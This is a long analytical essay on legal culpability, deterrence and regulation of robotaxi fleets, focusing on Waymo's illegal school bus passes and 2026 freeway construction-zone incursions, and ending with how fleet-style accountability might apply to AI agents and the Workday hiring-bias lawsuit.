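Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of illegally passing a school bus on each trip, and the fleet makes ten million trips. The expected number of violations is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

Even if the chance of a violation on each trip is only one in a million, a fleet that makes ten million independent trips has about a 99.995 per cent chance of at least one violation and about a 92 per cent chance of between five and 15. At the pace of Waymo's California service in September 2025, a fleet would make that many trips within a year.

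Knowledge means awareness that a result is practically certain, so an operator that expects violations with that certainty seems to break the law knowingly as soon as it starts the service. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons defended a distinction between knowing that a particular act will harm someone and knowing that some harm will occur across many acts. He thought that the second kind, statistical knowledge, is usually much less culpable. A construction company that builds enough towers can be nearly certain that a worker will die, but the law does not treat it like someone who drops a beam on a worker they can see.

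A company's apparent knowledge that its cars will break the law depends on how many trips are counted together. Suppose a hundred companies each make 100,000 trips, with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation on each trip. Each company would have only about a 10 per cent chance of any violation, so none would be practically certain to break the law, although the streets would be exactly as dangerous as if one company made all ten million trips. If the companies merged, the new owner would appear to be a knowing offender even though the cars drove the same way as before.

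American civil law has a similar limit. The commentary to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, would count near-certainty as intent only when the likely victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group in a limited area.

Simons's distinction is convincing when risk is spread thinly, but a software fault usually concentrates it in particular situations. An average of one violation per million trips could mean that a rare situation arises on one trip in 500,000 and the policy fails half the time it does. Once engineers have identified that situation, they know that a car in it has an even chance of breaking the law. In the Tesla investigation, several failures occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to correct them. A company that knew its cars often ran the red light at one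 junction and kept sending them through it would be much closer to knowing about a particular violation than to predicting an accident somewhere in America.

### When accepting the rate is reasonable

One argument for accepting ten violations is that no transport service can promise zero. A taxi company with a thousand human drivers can also be almost certain that some will illegally pass a school bus this year, and nobody treats opening the company as a crime. The Model Penal Code allows for this because its definition of recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk. A risk may be justified because the service is useful, because the alternatives are more dangerous, or because every known correction would cause worse errors elsewhere.

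The case for accepting a known risk weakens when the correction is cheap. Suppose a fleet's software would commit ten violations over ten million trips, each with an expected harm of $2,000. A repair that costs $5,000, including testing, and prevents nine of them would avert $18,000 of expected harm. An operator that knows this and still refuses the repair has no good justification for leaving the risk in place, even though it cannot predict which trips will go wrong.

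Fleet size matters despite Simons's objection. An operator that makes only a million trips would prevent about $1,800 of harm with the same $5,000 repair, and might reasonably spend the money on a more serious fault. Because software costs little to copy, the repair prevents more harm per dollar as the fleet grows. A larger fleet therefore removes excuses for leaving a known fault unrepaired, though scale alone doesn't make a careful operator a knowing offender.

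People often dislike seeing a company compare harms with costs. In 1973 Ford sent regulators an analysis of fires after rollover crashes. It estimated that an $11 change to each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks would cost about $137 million, and it valued 180 deaths and other losses at $49.5 million. The analysis became notorious, partly because critics linked it to the Pinto's fires in rear collisions, which it did not cover. The estimates may have been poor, but a company that never makes such comparisons will not necessarily make safer choices.

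Punishing companies more harshly for knowing their software's error rate also gives them a reason not to measure it, because the measurements would be evidence of knowledge, and without them a company may look merely negligent. The Model Penal Code partly addresses this problem by treating a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't exist. A manager who suspects that the cars are illegally passing school buses and tells staff not to check the recordings would have trouble claiming ignorance. The rule doesn't apply to a manager who never suspected anything, however many violations the unread records contain.

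Culpability could also depend on how much the company cared about the harm. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, argues that the usual ranking of culpability puts too much weight on what people believe and too little on their attitudes, including indifference to harm. Two operators might know their software has the same error rate, but one assigns engineers to reduce it while the other takes no action. This difference seems morally important, and emails, budgets and repair dates could help prove it. Simons also warns against punishing bad attitudes that have too little connection to a wrongful act, so an engineer's callous email should count for little if the company promptly fixed the fault.

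## Should a fleet be compared with human drivers, and how?

By mid-January 2026 Waymo had received 24 tickets for passing school buses in Austin. The company replied that its cars had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Operators generally argue that regulators should judge a fleet by how many people it hurts, because any fleet that drives millions of miles will accumulate violations.

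In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman imagines a human driver who contests a ticket by arguing that they have passed dozens of school buses and not hit a child yet, an argument no court would accept. Koopman thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe in each specific situation as a careful and competent human driver, so a good average safety record cannot excuse software that is known to handle a particular situation badly.

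The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A fleet's overall crash rate is the best evidence of whether a city is safer with the service than without it. It has little bearing on whether the operator should correct a particular fault, because Waymo's cars could stop for every school bus and keep all their other advantages. The overall rate would be a reason not to correct the fault only if doing so made the cars worse at something else.

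### Crash rates

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It includes crashes regardless of fault in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
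| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo releases the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

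Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, its advantage over human drivers would still be large, but it would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for humans, but the sample was small. Waymo's later data show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin over 21 million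 miles.

### Criticisms of the comparison

The most common complaint is that the average human driver sets a low standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) made this point in its headline on the IIHS study. Waymo has compared its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulated conflicts, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Human drivers also tend to have older cars. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a new car much safer and the driving software then makes it somewhat less safe. The car could still be safer than the average vehicle on the road, even if it would be safer still with a human driver. Waymo's advantage is probably too large for newer equipment to explain all of it, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the equipment from that of the software.

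The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo introduced its school bus flaw in August 2025, so the miles its cars drove before then could not have revealed it. Koopman considers this a serious weakness in any argument based on accumulated experience.

Crash rates are a limited measure of how safely a fleet drives around school buses, mainly because they leave out violations in which nobody gets hit. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023. If human drivers made about 40 million illegal passes a year throughout that period, there was one death for every 11 million passes. At $20 million a death, the expected cost of a pass would be only about $2, although this leaves out injuries, and a pass with a child in the road is far more dangerous than most. A fleet could therefore ignore stop arms for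 years without its crash record showing it.

### How often people pass school buses

The best-known national figure on illegal school bus passing comes from an annual survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services. On one day in the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 bus drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes, or about one for every two drivers. Scaled up to every school bus driver and a 180-day school year, that is 38.4 million illegal passes, down from 45.2 million two years earlier (School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, ‘Still Too Many’*).

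Participation in the survey is voluntary, and bus drivers have to count violations while looking after children. The survey also doesn't record how many vehicles stopped correctly. Michael Hout, a psychologist who studies why drivers miss stop arms, has urged researchers to collect that number too, because a count of violations alone can't show how likely a driver is to commit one.

Austin ISD's cameras provide a more reliable count of violations, and police review each one. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said the district had issued more than 7,000 tickets and that about 98 per cent of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Koopman concludes that human drivers are "more trainable" than a Waymo.

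The 98 per cent figure is weaker evidence that tickets work than it looks. If about 500,000 people drive in the district, at least 98.6 per cent of them got no ticket. Ticketed drivers were therefore no less likely than anyone else to be caught, and possibly slightly more likely. Those ticketed in December also had only a few days to reoffend. To find out whether tickets work, the district would need to follow similar drivers with and without a ticket for the same length of time.

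Waymo's claim has even less published evidence behind it. The company told reporters in January that it was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers" (Insurance Journal), but it released neither its own violation rate nor a human rate for comparison.

### Adjusting for exposure

Koopman compares Waymo's violations per vehicle with those of human drivers. Waymo had 24 violations for about 200 cars in Austin, a rate of 12 per cent, against roughly 1 per cent for human drivers. But a robotaxi works most of the day and covers several times as many miles as a family car, so extra driving explains some of the difference.

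One way to adjust for this is to convert Waymo's miles into human driver-years of 13,500 miles each. The calculation for Austin, from mid-August 2025 to mid-January 2026, needs three assumptions:

- Waymo drove about 5 million miles in the city. Its total there was 21.1 million by June 2026, and an even spread since public service began in March 2025 would give 6.6 million for these five months, but the service was still growing.
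- About 500,000 people drive in the district, which has roughly 700,000 residents by Koopman's estimate.
- The 7,000 tickets cover the same five months.

Waymo's 5 million miles are then equal to about 370 driver-years, and the human drivers' five months to about 208,000:

Waymo: 24 ÷ 370 ≈ 0.065 violations per driver-year

Human drivers: 7,000 ÷ 208,000 ≈ 0.034 violations per driver-year

On these assumptions, Waymo's cars passed school buses about twice as often per mile as people did. A typical human driver who drove 5 million miles would have received about 12 tickets, so most, but not all, of the gap in Koopman's comparison disappears.

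The result depends heavily on the period the tickets cover and on where people drive. School Transportation News reported a figure of just over 7,000 alongside earlier totals of 10,000 to 12,000 a year, so the tickets may cover a longer period. If they cover a full year, Waymo did almost five times worse than human drivers. But people drive many of their miles on freeways or outside the district, where they will not meet an Austin school bus. If half their miles were like that, the two rates would be about equal.

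National figures give a very different impression. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and 38.4 million illegal passes work out to 0.16 per driver-year. Waymo drove about 144 million miles between October 2025 and June 2026, based on the difference between its latest total and the 127 million miles in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). At that pace, it drives about 14,000 driver-years annually. If its cars drove like average Americans, they would illegally pass some 2,300 school buses a year, whereas the public record contains at least 33 passes.

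| Comparison | Waymo | Human drivers | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per vehicle, Austin | 12% | about 1% | Waymo 12 times worse |
| Per driver-year, Austin | 0.065 | 0.034 | Waymo twice as bad |
| Per driver-year, Austin, if half of human miles are elsewhere | 0.065 | 0.067 | About equal |
| Per driver-year, Waymo in Austin against the national survey | 0.065 | 0.16 | Waymo 2.5 times better |
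| Per driver-year, all known Waymo passes against the national survey | 0.003 | 0.16 | Waymo about 50 times better |

The last comparison is the least fair. It divides Waymo's school bus passes in two cities by its miles in all cities, which assumes that no Waymo passed a school bus anywhere else. Both comparisons with the national survey also compare confirmed violations by Waymo with bus drivers' own counts for everyone else. The Austin rows are better because the same police judged both groups using the same cameras.

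Violations per mile are still only a proxy for what matters, which is how often a car fails to wait when it meets a stopped school bus. Waymo mentioned "thousands" of encounters a week nationwide. If that means 2,000 to 9,000, and a tenth were in Austin, its cars would have had roughly 3,600 to 16,200 encounters there over 18 school weeks and broken the law in one of every 150 to 675.

If each of the district's 519 buses makes 30 stops a day and meets two human-driven vehicles at each stop, the 7,000 tickets represent about one violation per 400 encounters, which is within Waymo's range. The public evidence is therefore not enough to show whether Waymo drove better or worse around school buses than people did in late 2025.

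Better data would be fairly easy to get. Waymo could publish its encounters, and the district could use a sample of bus footage to count the drivers who stopped. Comparing vehicles at the same stops would also matter, because drivers obey the law much less on some roads than on others.

### When only one side is recorded

Comparing a fleet's tickets with human drivers' tickets is fair only if both groups are about equally likely to be caught. *Ideal Enforcement* (Smith, Michael and Ehsani, 2024) uses traffic law to consider what should happen as technology makes nearly every violation detectable. A shorter essay on Smith's website, also called *Ideal enforcement*, says Americans regularly flout many laws "with little consequence". It distinguishes perfect enforcement, which catches every violation, from ideal enforcement, which does the most good for society after accounting for its drawbacks.

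Some traffic rules work tolerably well only because enforcement is imperfect. Authorities often set speed limits that they expect 15 per cent of drivers to exceed. A driver may cross a double yellow line to give a cyclist more room, and an officer who sees it will probably do nothing. Continuous detection also makes it hard to count offences, because someone who speeds for two 20-minute periods in an hour could have committed one offence, two or forty.

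Most human violations go unpunished even where cameras are widespread. In TexEdNews' *Survey*, Texas bus drivers reported an average of 1.3 illegal passes per bus on one day in April 2024. At that rate, Austin's 519 buses would see about 61,000 passes in 90 school days, and 7,000 tickets would cover roughly one in nine. Some of the unticketed passes may not have met the police's definition of a violation. If all of them did, a $300 ticket costs human drivers an average of about $33 per pass.

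A robotaxi records its own driving, so authorities could in principle fine its operator for every violation. The operator would then pay $300 per pass, while a human driver pays an average of $33 per pass under the same rule. If a legislature had set the fine high because it expected to catch few offenders, fining every violation would also punish the operator more than the offence deserved.

However, this inequality is mostly a future problem. Police don't receive a feed of Waymo's recordings, and Waymo's school bus tickets in Austin came from the same cameras that catch other drivers. For other moving violations in Austin, a robotaxi may be less likely than a human driver to get a ticket, because citing one takes an officer much longer.

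Stricter treatment of fleets can also be reasonable. *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that a fleet owner can follow complex rules more easily than an individual can, and that regulators face less political resistance from a few companies than from tens of millions of motorists. Human drivers often get leniency because they made a mistake or can't afford the fine, but neither reason applies well to a company that has known about a fault for weeks. For minor offences such as crossing a line to give a cyclist room, a regulator could check the fleet's recordings for dangerous patterns without bringing a charge for each offence. For illegally passing school buses, it is better to equalise treatment by catching more human drivers.

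### Criteria beyond the average

Koopman and Widen accept that an automated vehicle should cause less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, but they consider this only one of six requirements. A fleet should also:

- avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people
- almost never drive in a way that would be negligent in a human
- follow the industry's own safety standards
- keep each specific risk within what regulators consider reasonable
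- meet ethical concerns such as openness about crashes and not using test drivers as scapegoats.

Two hypothetical fleets illustrate the problem with averages. One halves road deaths, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. The other cuts pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, but all the remaining deaths happen because its cars roll through stop signs. Most people would find either result hard to accept, partly because the deaths have a common cause that the company could presumably fix.

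These examples are a convincing argument for repair and, in the first case, for restricting the cars around school buses until the repair is done. They are a less convincing argument for banning the first fleet, because a ban would lead to more deaths, including those of other children, than it prevented.

Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA already tends to act against a particular dangerous behaviour, such as Tesla's rolling stops, without asking whether the whole vehicle is safer than a human driver.

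The rule against shifting risk is harder to apply. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had, so there is no sign that its cars protect passengers at the expense of people outside. But those figures do not count children near school buses separately. If the figures were divided into enough small categories, some group would look worse off by chance. Regulators could avoid this by choosing the groups and situations before they see the results, and by requiring operators to report how often their cars encounter each one.

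## Do fines, recalls and restrictions change what the software does?

Better data on how a fleet drives will protect people only if someone can then get the operator to change the software. Economists usually approach this problem with Gary Becker's 1968 theory. Becker treated punishment as a price, so that a person breaks the law when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the simplest version, which A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later developed, the right fine is the harm divided by the chance of being caught. If a violation causes $2,000 of harm on average and police catch one in nine, the fine should be $18,000.

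A fleet operator that follows this logic repairs a fault when the repair costs less than the sanctions and lost business it expects to avoid.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator has 10,000 cars with a fault that will send them into closed freeway lanes 200 times in the coming year. Repairing it costs $3 million. Police ticket half the violations at $500 each. If the operator hides the defect from the federal regulator, it has a 1 per cent chance of paying the maximum penalty for a related series of violations, about $139 million. It also has a 50 per cent chance of losing access to freeways for 90 days, at $100,000 of profit a day. All these numbers are invented except the federal maximum.

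| Sanction | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 200 × 50% × $500 | $50,000 |
| Capped federal penalty | 1% × $139 million | about $1.4 million |
| Lost freeway access | 50% × 90 × $100,000 | $4.5 million |

The threat of losing access to freeways is enough by itself to justify the repair. Tickets would have to cost $30,000 each to justify it on their own. The federal penalty is very large but unlikely, and an operator that reports the defect on time can ignore it.

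The result depends on the likelihood of the sanctions as much as on their size. If the chance of a restriction were 10 per cent instead of 50, the expected cost of all three sanctions together would be about $2.3 million, and the operator would save money by not fixing the fault.

A restriction also gives the operator a reason to fix the software quickly. A ticket costs the same whether the repair takes a week or a year, but in this example each day off the freeways costs another $100,000.

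Under the theory, a sanction would also be wasteful if it pushed the operator into a $3 million repair when the 200 violations had caused only $1 million of harm. But regulators seldom know the harm this precisely, and most people would not want them to wait for a good estimate while cars were driving among road workers.

### Who holds the recordings

A regulator with full access to a robotaxi's recordings could catch nearly every violation and charge $2,000 instead of $18,000 for the same deterrent effect.

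But operators control those recordings. Waymo found the first school bus pass that it linked to its 2025 recall through its own monitoring, and NHTSA's recall file notes that nobody had issued a citation for it. When NHTSA demanded records of further incidents that December, it limited them to those in which Waymo was "aware of an allegation", so a pass that nobody had noticed in the recordings might not have counted. Police don't have automatic access either. Waymo considers requests for footage through formal legal process, such as search warrants and court orders, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). That protects passengers and passers-by from casual surveillance, but it also means that an officer usually has to know about an incident before asking for the video.

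Louis Kaplow and Shavell suggested in 1994 that offenders who report themselves should pay roughly what they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. An offender with a one-in-nine chance of an $18,000 fine would pay $2,000. Deterrence stays the same, and the authorities save the cost of finding the violation. This could suit fleets well, as long as the regulator could audit enough recordings to make staying silent risky.

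### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. Its trouble with construction zones in 2026 is the best available test of how an operator responds to different kinds of pressure.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five similar incidents followed on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that an internal Waymo committee then restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Waymo did not specify in the report whether the restriction applied outside Phoenix.

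On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and the company filed it with NHTSA on 17 June. It covered 3,871 cars, all the ones that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one anyway. The company started installing the software on 16 June,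 returned to the freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

The cars were entering closed lanes again by October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. California's DMV pointed to 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

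The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. The car briefly went onto the shoulder. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, and that video of the incident spread widely.

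Waymo updated its software that same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall report, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, on 9 November, three Waymos entered lanes coned off for construction.

The DMV describes an incursion by three cars on 5 November, and Waymo describes one by three cars on 9 November. These could be two separate events, or one event that somebody misdated. Only an incursion on the later date would show that the cars were still making the mistake after the update.

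### California's order

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing.

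The order became public on 17 November. Waymo said the same day that it had also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority over the last three. Waymo called the wider pause temporary and said it would use the time to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars are still tested on freeways, with a trained specialist on board.

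On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its entire fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still developing the repair, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

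California's restriction still appears to be in force. The DMV said the restriction would stay until Waymo demonstrated effective corrective action, and EconoTimes reported that neither side had set a date for a return. Waymo had not finished a repair by 30 November, when Rivers wrote, and the DMV had not announced any change by early December.

### How Waymo responded to each sanction

| Sanction | Waymo's response | What happened afterwards |
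|---|---|---|
| San Francisco parking tickets | Paid valid tickets | Tickets per car did not fall |
| School bus citations and recall, 2025 | Updated the software before filing the recall | Cars continued to pass stopped buses until at least March 2026 |
| Freeway recall, June 2026 | Paused freeway service, updated the software and returned | Cars entered closed lanes again by October |
| California restriction, November 2026 | Left freeways in all five areas | No driverless freeway service and no finished repair |

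The largest change in where the cars drove followed the restriction, and an order covering one state preceded a pause in four. That fits the deterrence model, because the order took away an important part of Waymo's service and would remain in force until the DMV was satisfied. Parking tickets, which averaged about $115, had no comparable effect.

The effect of the recalls is harder to judge because the repairs began before the filings. Waymo had finished the school bus update before it filed that recall, and it started installing the June freeway update the day before filing. The prospect of a recall may still have sped up the repairs.

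There is also good reason to doubt that the DMV's order alone explains the pause outside California. Waymo had restricted its own freeway driving in April and May, apparently without a state order. By mid-November, a video of a car trying to pass the police had spread widely and three more incursions had occurred days after an update, so Waymo might have left the freeways even without the DMV's order.

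The order did change who decides when the cars can return to freeways. In June Waymo made that decision itself, 37 days after the May restriction began. This time it needs the DMV's agreement in California. If Waymo returns to freeways in Phoenix or Miami long before California lets it, that would suggest the order is keeping the cars off California freeways longer than the company would have chosen.

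The record also doesn't show that fines never work. San Francisco's parking tickets were small, and a $30,000 fine for entering a construction zone might have produced a very different response. California's fines of up to $10,000 for obstructing emergency responders, which start in 2028, will be a better test.

It is also too early to credit the restriction with fixing the software. Cars that stay off freeways can't enter closed freeway lanes, so a December without incidents would provide almost no evidence about whether the software has changed.

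### Why software repairs fail

The theory assumes that an operator can fix its software if it spends enough. Waymo's engineers changed the software after the school bus passes and the May incursions, but both problems came back in some form. Stronger incentives might have led to more testing, but some faults are hard to remove.

These failures are hard to fix partly because the dangerous situations are rare and vary a lot. In Phoenix the cars missed ramp closure signs, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones from the next lane. A planned closure can go on a map in advance, but a lane closure after a crash may not be on any map. Engineers can replay known failures in simulation, but this helps less with failures nobody has seen yet.

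Rare failures also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a car wrongly enters one in every 10,000 closed lanes it meets. Even with no repair at all, the chance of 30,000 encounters in a row without a failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05.

The fleet would need about 30,000 consecutive successes before engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate had fallen below one in 10,000. Before then, a few months without an incident can look like success. The earliest incident that Rivers reports from the November recall came 14 weeks after Waymo returned to the freeways.

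Remote assistance can also fail, as it did in January when the remote agent gave a wrong answer about a school bus. The June freeway repair relied more on remote staff once a car was inside a construction zone. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 950 feet in ten seconds, so an answer may arrive too late unless the car has already slowed down. The repair was also meant to slow cars down, but only when the software detected a possible construction zone.

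Updates can also break behaviour that used to work, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. According to NHTSA's recall file, the features that keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses were older than that release. An engineer who tested them separately from the new prediction software could therefore have missed the problem.

The May incursions also happened partly because the software ranked its priorities badly and sometimes put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone. Such a ranking is hard to correct without side effects. If engineers give cones too much weight, a car might brake hard for a stray cone in fast traffic. Companies usually rerun old test cases before a release to catch these side effects, but they can't test every combination.

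An operator can limit where its cars go until a repair works, as Waymo did in another 2026 recall, over flooded roads. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent repair.

The chance that a repair will fail also affects whether the operator pays for it. In the worked example, a $3 million repair would save about $5.9 million in expected costs if it were certain to work, but slightly less than $3 million if it had an even chance of working. In the second case, an operator might reasonably decide against it. A regulator can change that decision by keeping the cars out of the dangerous area until the operator shows that the repair works, which is roughly what California has done.

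Potter reports that the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. Waymo's supervised tests could supply some of it. The most useful figures would be how many closed lanes the cars encountered and how often the specialist had to take over, counting only tests of the software version Waymo plans to release.

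## AI agents running in many instances

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because one company controls all of them and needs the state's permit to run them. Few AI agents are controlled by a single company that needs a permit to run them. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as answering customers or writing code, without a person approving each one. Usually one company (the developer) makes the model, another (the deployer) builds it into a service, and a user tells the agent what to do. When an agent breaks the law, the developer, deployer and user can each plausibly blame the other two.

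### What agents share with a fleet

A popular model may run in millions of sessions at once. Each session is an instance, much like one robotaxi in a fleet, so a flaw in the model can produce the same mistake for many unrelated people. A developer that hosts its own model can also correct the flaw everywhere with one update.

An update can spread a new fault just as quickly. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine a hedge fund whose trading software depends on another company's model. If that company changes the model, the fund's trades could shift without triggering any of the fund's alarms, and it is unclear who would be accountable. Waymo's August 2025 release also introduced a fault, but Waymo wrote the release itself and was monitoring the cars that ran it.

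An agent's policy is harder to define than a robotaxi's, because the agent's behaviour depends on the deployer's instructions as well as the model. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) treats the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits as one "configuration", and argues that a safety claim holds only for the tested configuration. If two airlines give the same model different instructions, their agents could have only some mistakes in common.

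*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues want a register that links each agent to a legal person, and they are promoting their own design for one. The gap they describe is real, though. Someone who receives a fraudulent email from an agent may have no way to learn which model wrote it or who set the agent running.

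The United States has no general operating permit for agents and no equivalent of vehicle recall law. Updates also don't always reach every copy, because some developers publish models for anyone to download and cannot correct copies that run on other people's computers.

### What the five views would need

| View | What a robotaxi fleet provides | What agents would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket every violation | Number plates, cameras and a named recipient | A way to trace each act to a company, and someone to observe it |
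| One record | One operator with one permit | A rule on whose record counts, and figures for exposure |
| Repair | Recall law and updates that reach every car | A duty to report and correct faults, including in older copies |
| Criminal responsibility | One company whose managers see the incidents | A rule for knowledge divided among several companies |
| Civil claims | Victims who can see what hit them | Victims who know that an agent was involved, and claims that cover financial loss |

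Tickets would transfer least well to AI agents. They suit strict-liability offences that a camera can record. An agent is more likely to commit fraud, break into a computer or misuse personal data, and many of those offences require a mental state.

The single record could count against the developer, the deployers, or both. If violations counted only against the developer, it would answer for mistakes caused by one deployer's careless instructions. If they counted only against deployers, thousands of small businesses might each show one violation, and nobody would see the pattern. Recording each violation against both would avoid these problems, provided the record identified the configuration and how often people used it.

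A regulator could then restrict a model narrowly, for example by barring it from making payments. deVadoss warns that a count of failures will always favour withdrawing an agent, because it leaves out the cost of the agent's replacement. Suppose an agent fails on five tasks in 100 and human staff fail on two. Replacing the agent with staff prevents three failures per 100 tasks, but this is worthwhile only if the staff's extra cost for those 100 tasks is lower than the harm from the three failures. A count of a robotaxi's failures likewise leaves out the cost of its passengers switching to human drivers.

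Repair seems to suit developer-hosted models best, since the developer can act quickly once it knows about a fault. Criminal and civil liability depend more on how courts divide responsibility, which a few cases have begun to test.

### Workday: one system, many employers

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruitment software. Derek Mobley applied for over 100 jobs through it and got none. He sued, alleging that Workday's AI features discriminate by race, age and disability, and four other applicants over 40 joined the age claim.

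That claim relies on disparate impact, a theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. One rejection proves almost nothing under this theory because the violation is the pattern of rejections. Each illegal pass of a school bus, by contrast, is an offence on its own.

In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily allowed job applicants over 40 to sue Workday together. Workday had objected that each employer chose whether to switch on the AI features and how much weight to give them. Lin found a "unified policy" in the software itself, which scored, sorted, ranked or screened everyone in the group, although in employment law a "policy" usually means an employer's practice. The claims would "rise and fall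 together" because the question of whether the software disadvantaged people over 40 had the same answer for all the applicants. The effect might be stronger at some employers than others, but Lin noted that this is true of nearly every large case of this kind.

The judge also limited this liability, saying that Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet if its software merely applied criteria that the employer alone chose. A vendor's liability therefore depends on how much its software contributes to the decision, which is a sensible test for other AI agents too.

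Workday also objected to the scale of the case, saying that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period at issue, so notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegations of widespread discrimination were no reason to leave the people affected uninformed.

The ruling was preliminary. Plaintiffs at that stage need little more than plausible allegations, and the ruling only allowed other applicants to receive notice and join. More than 15,000 have joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs survived another attempt to have discrimination claims dismissed in June 2026. They are also seeking class actions over race, sex, age and disability.

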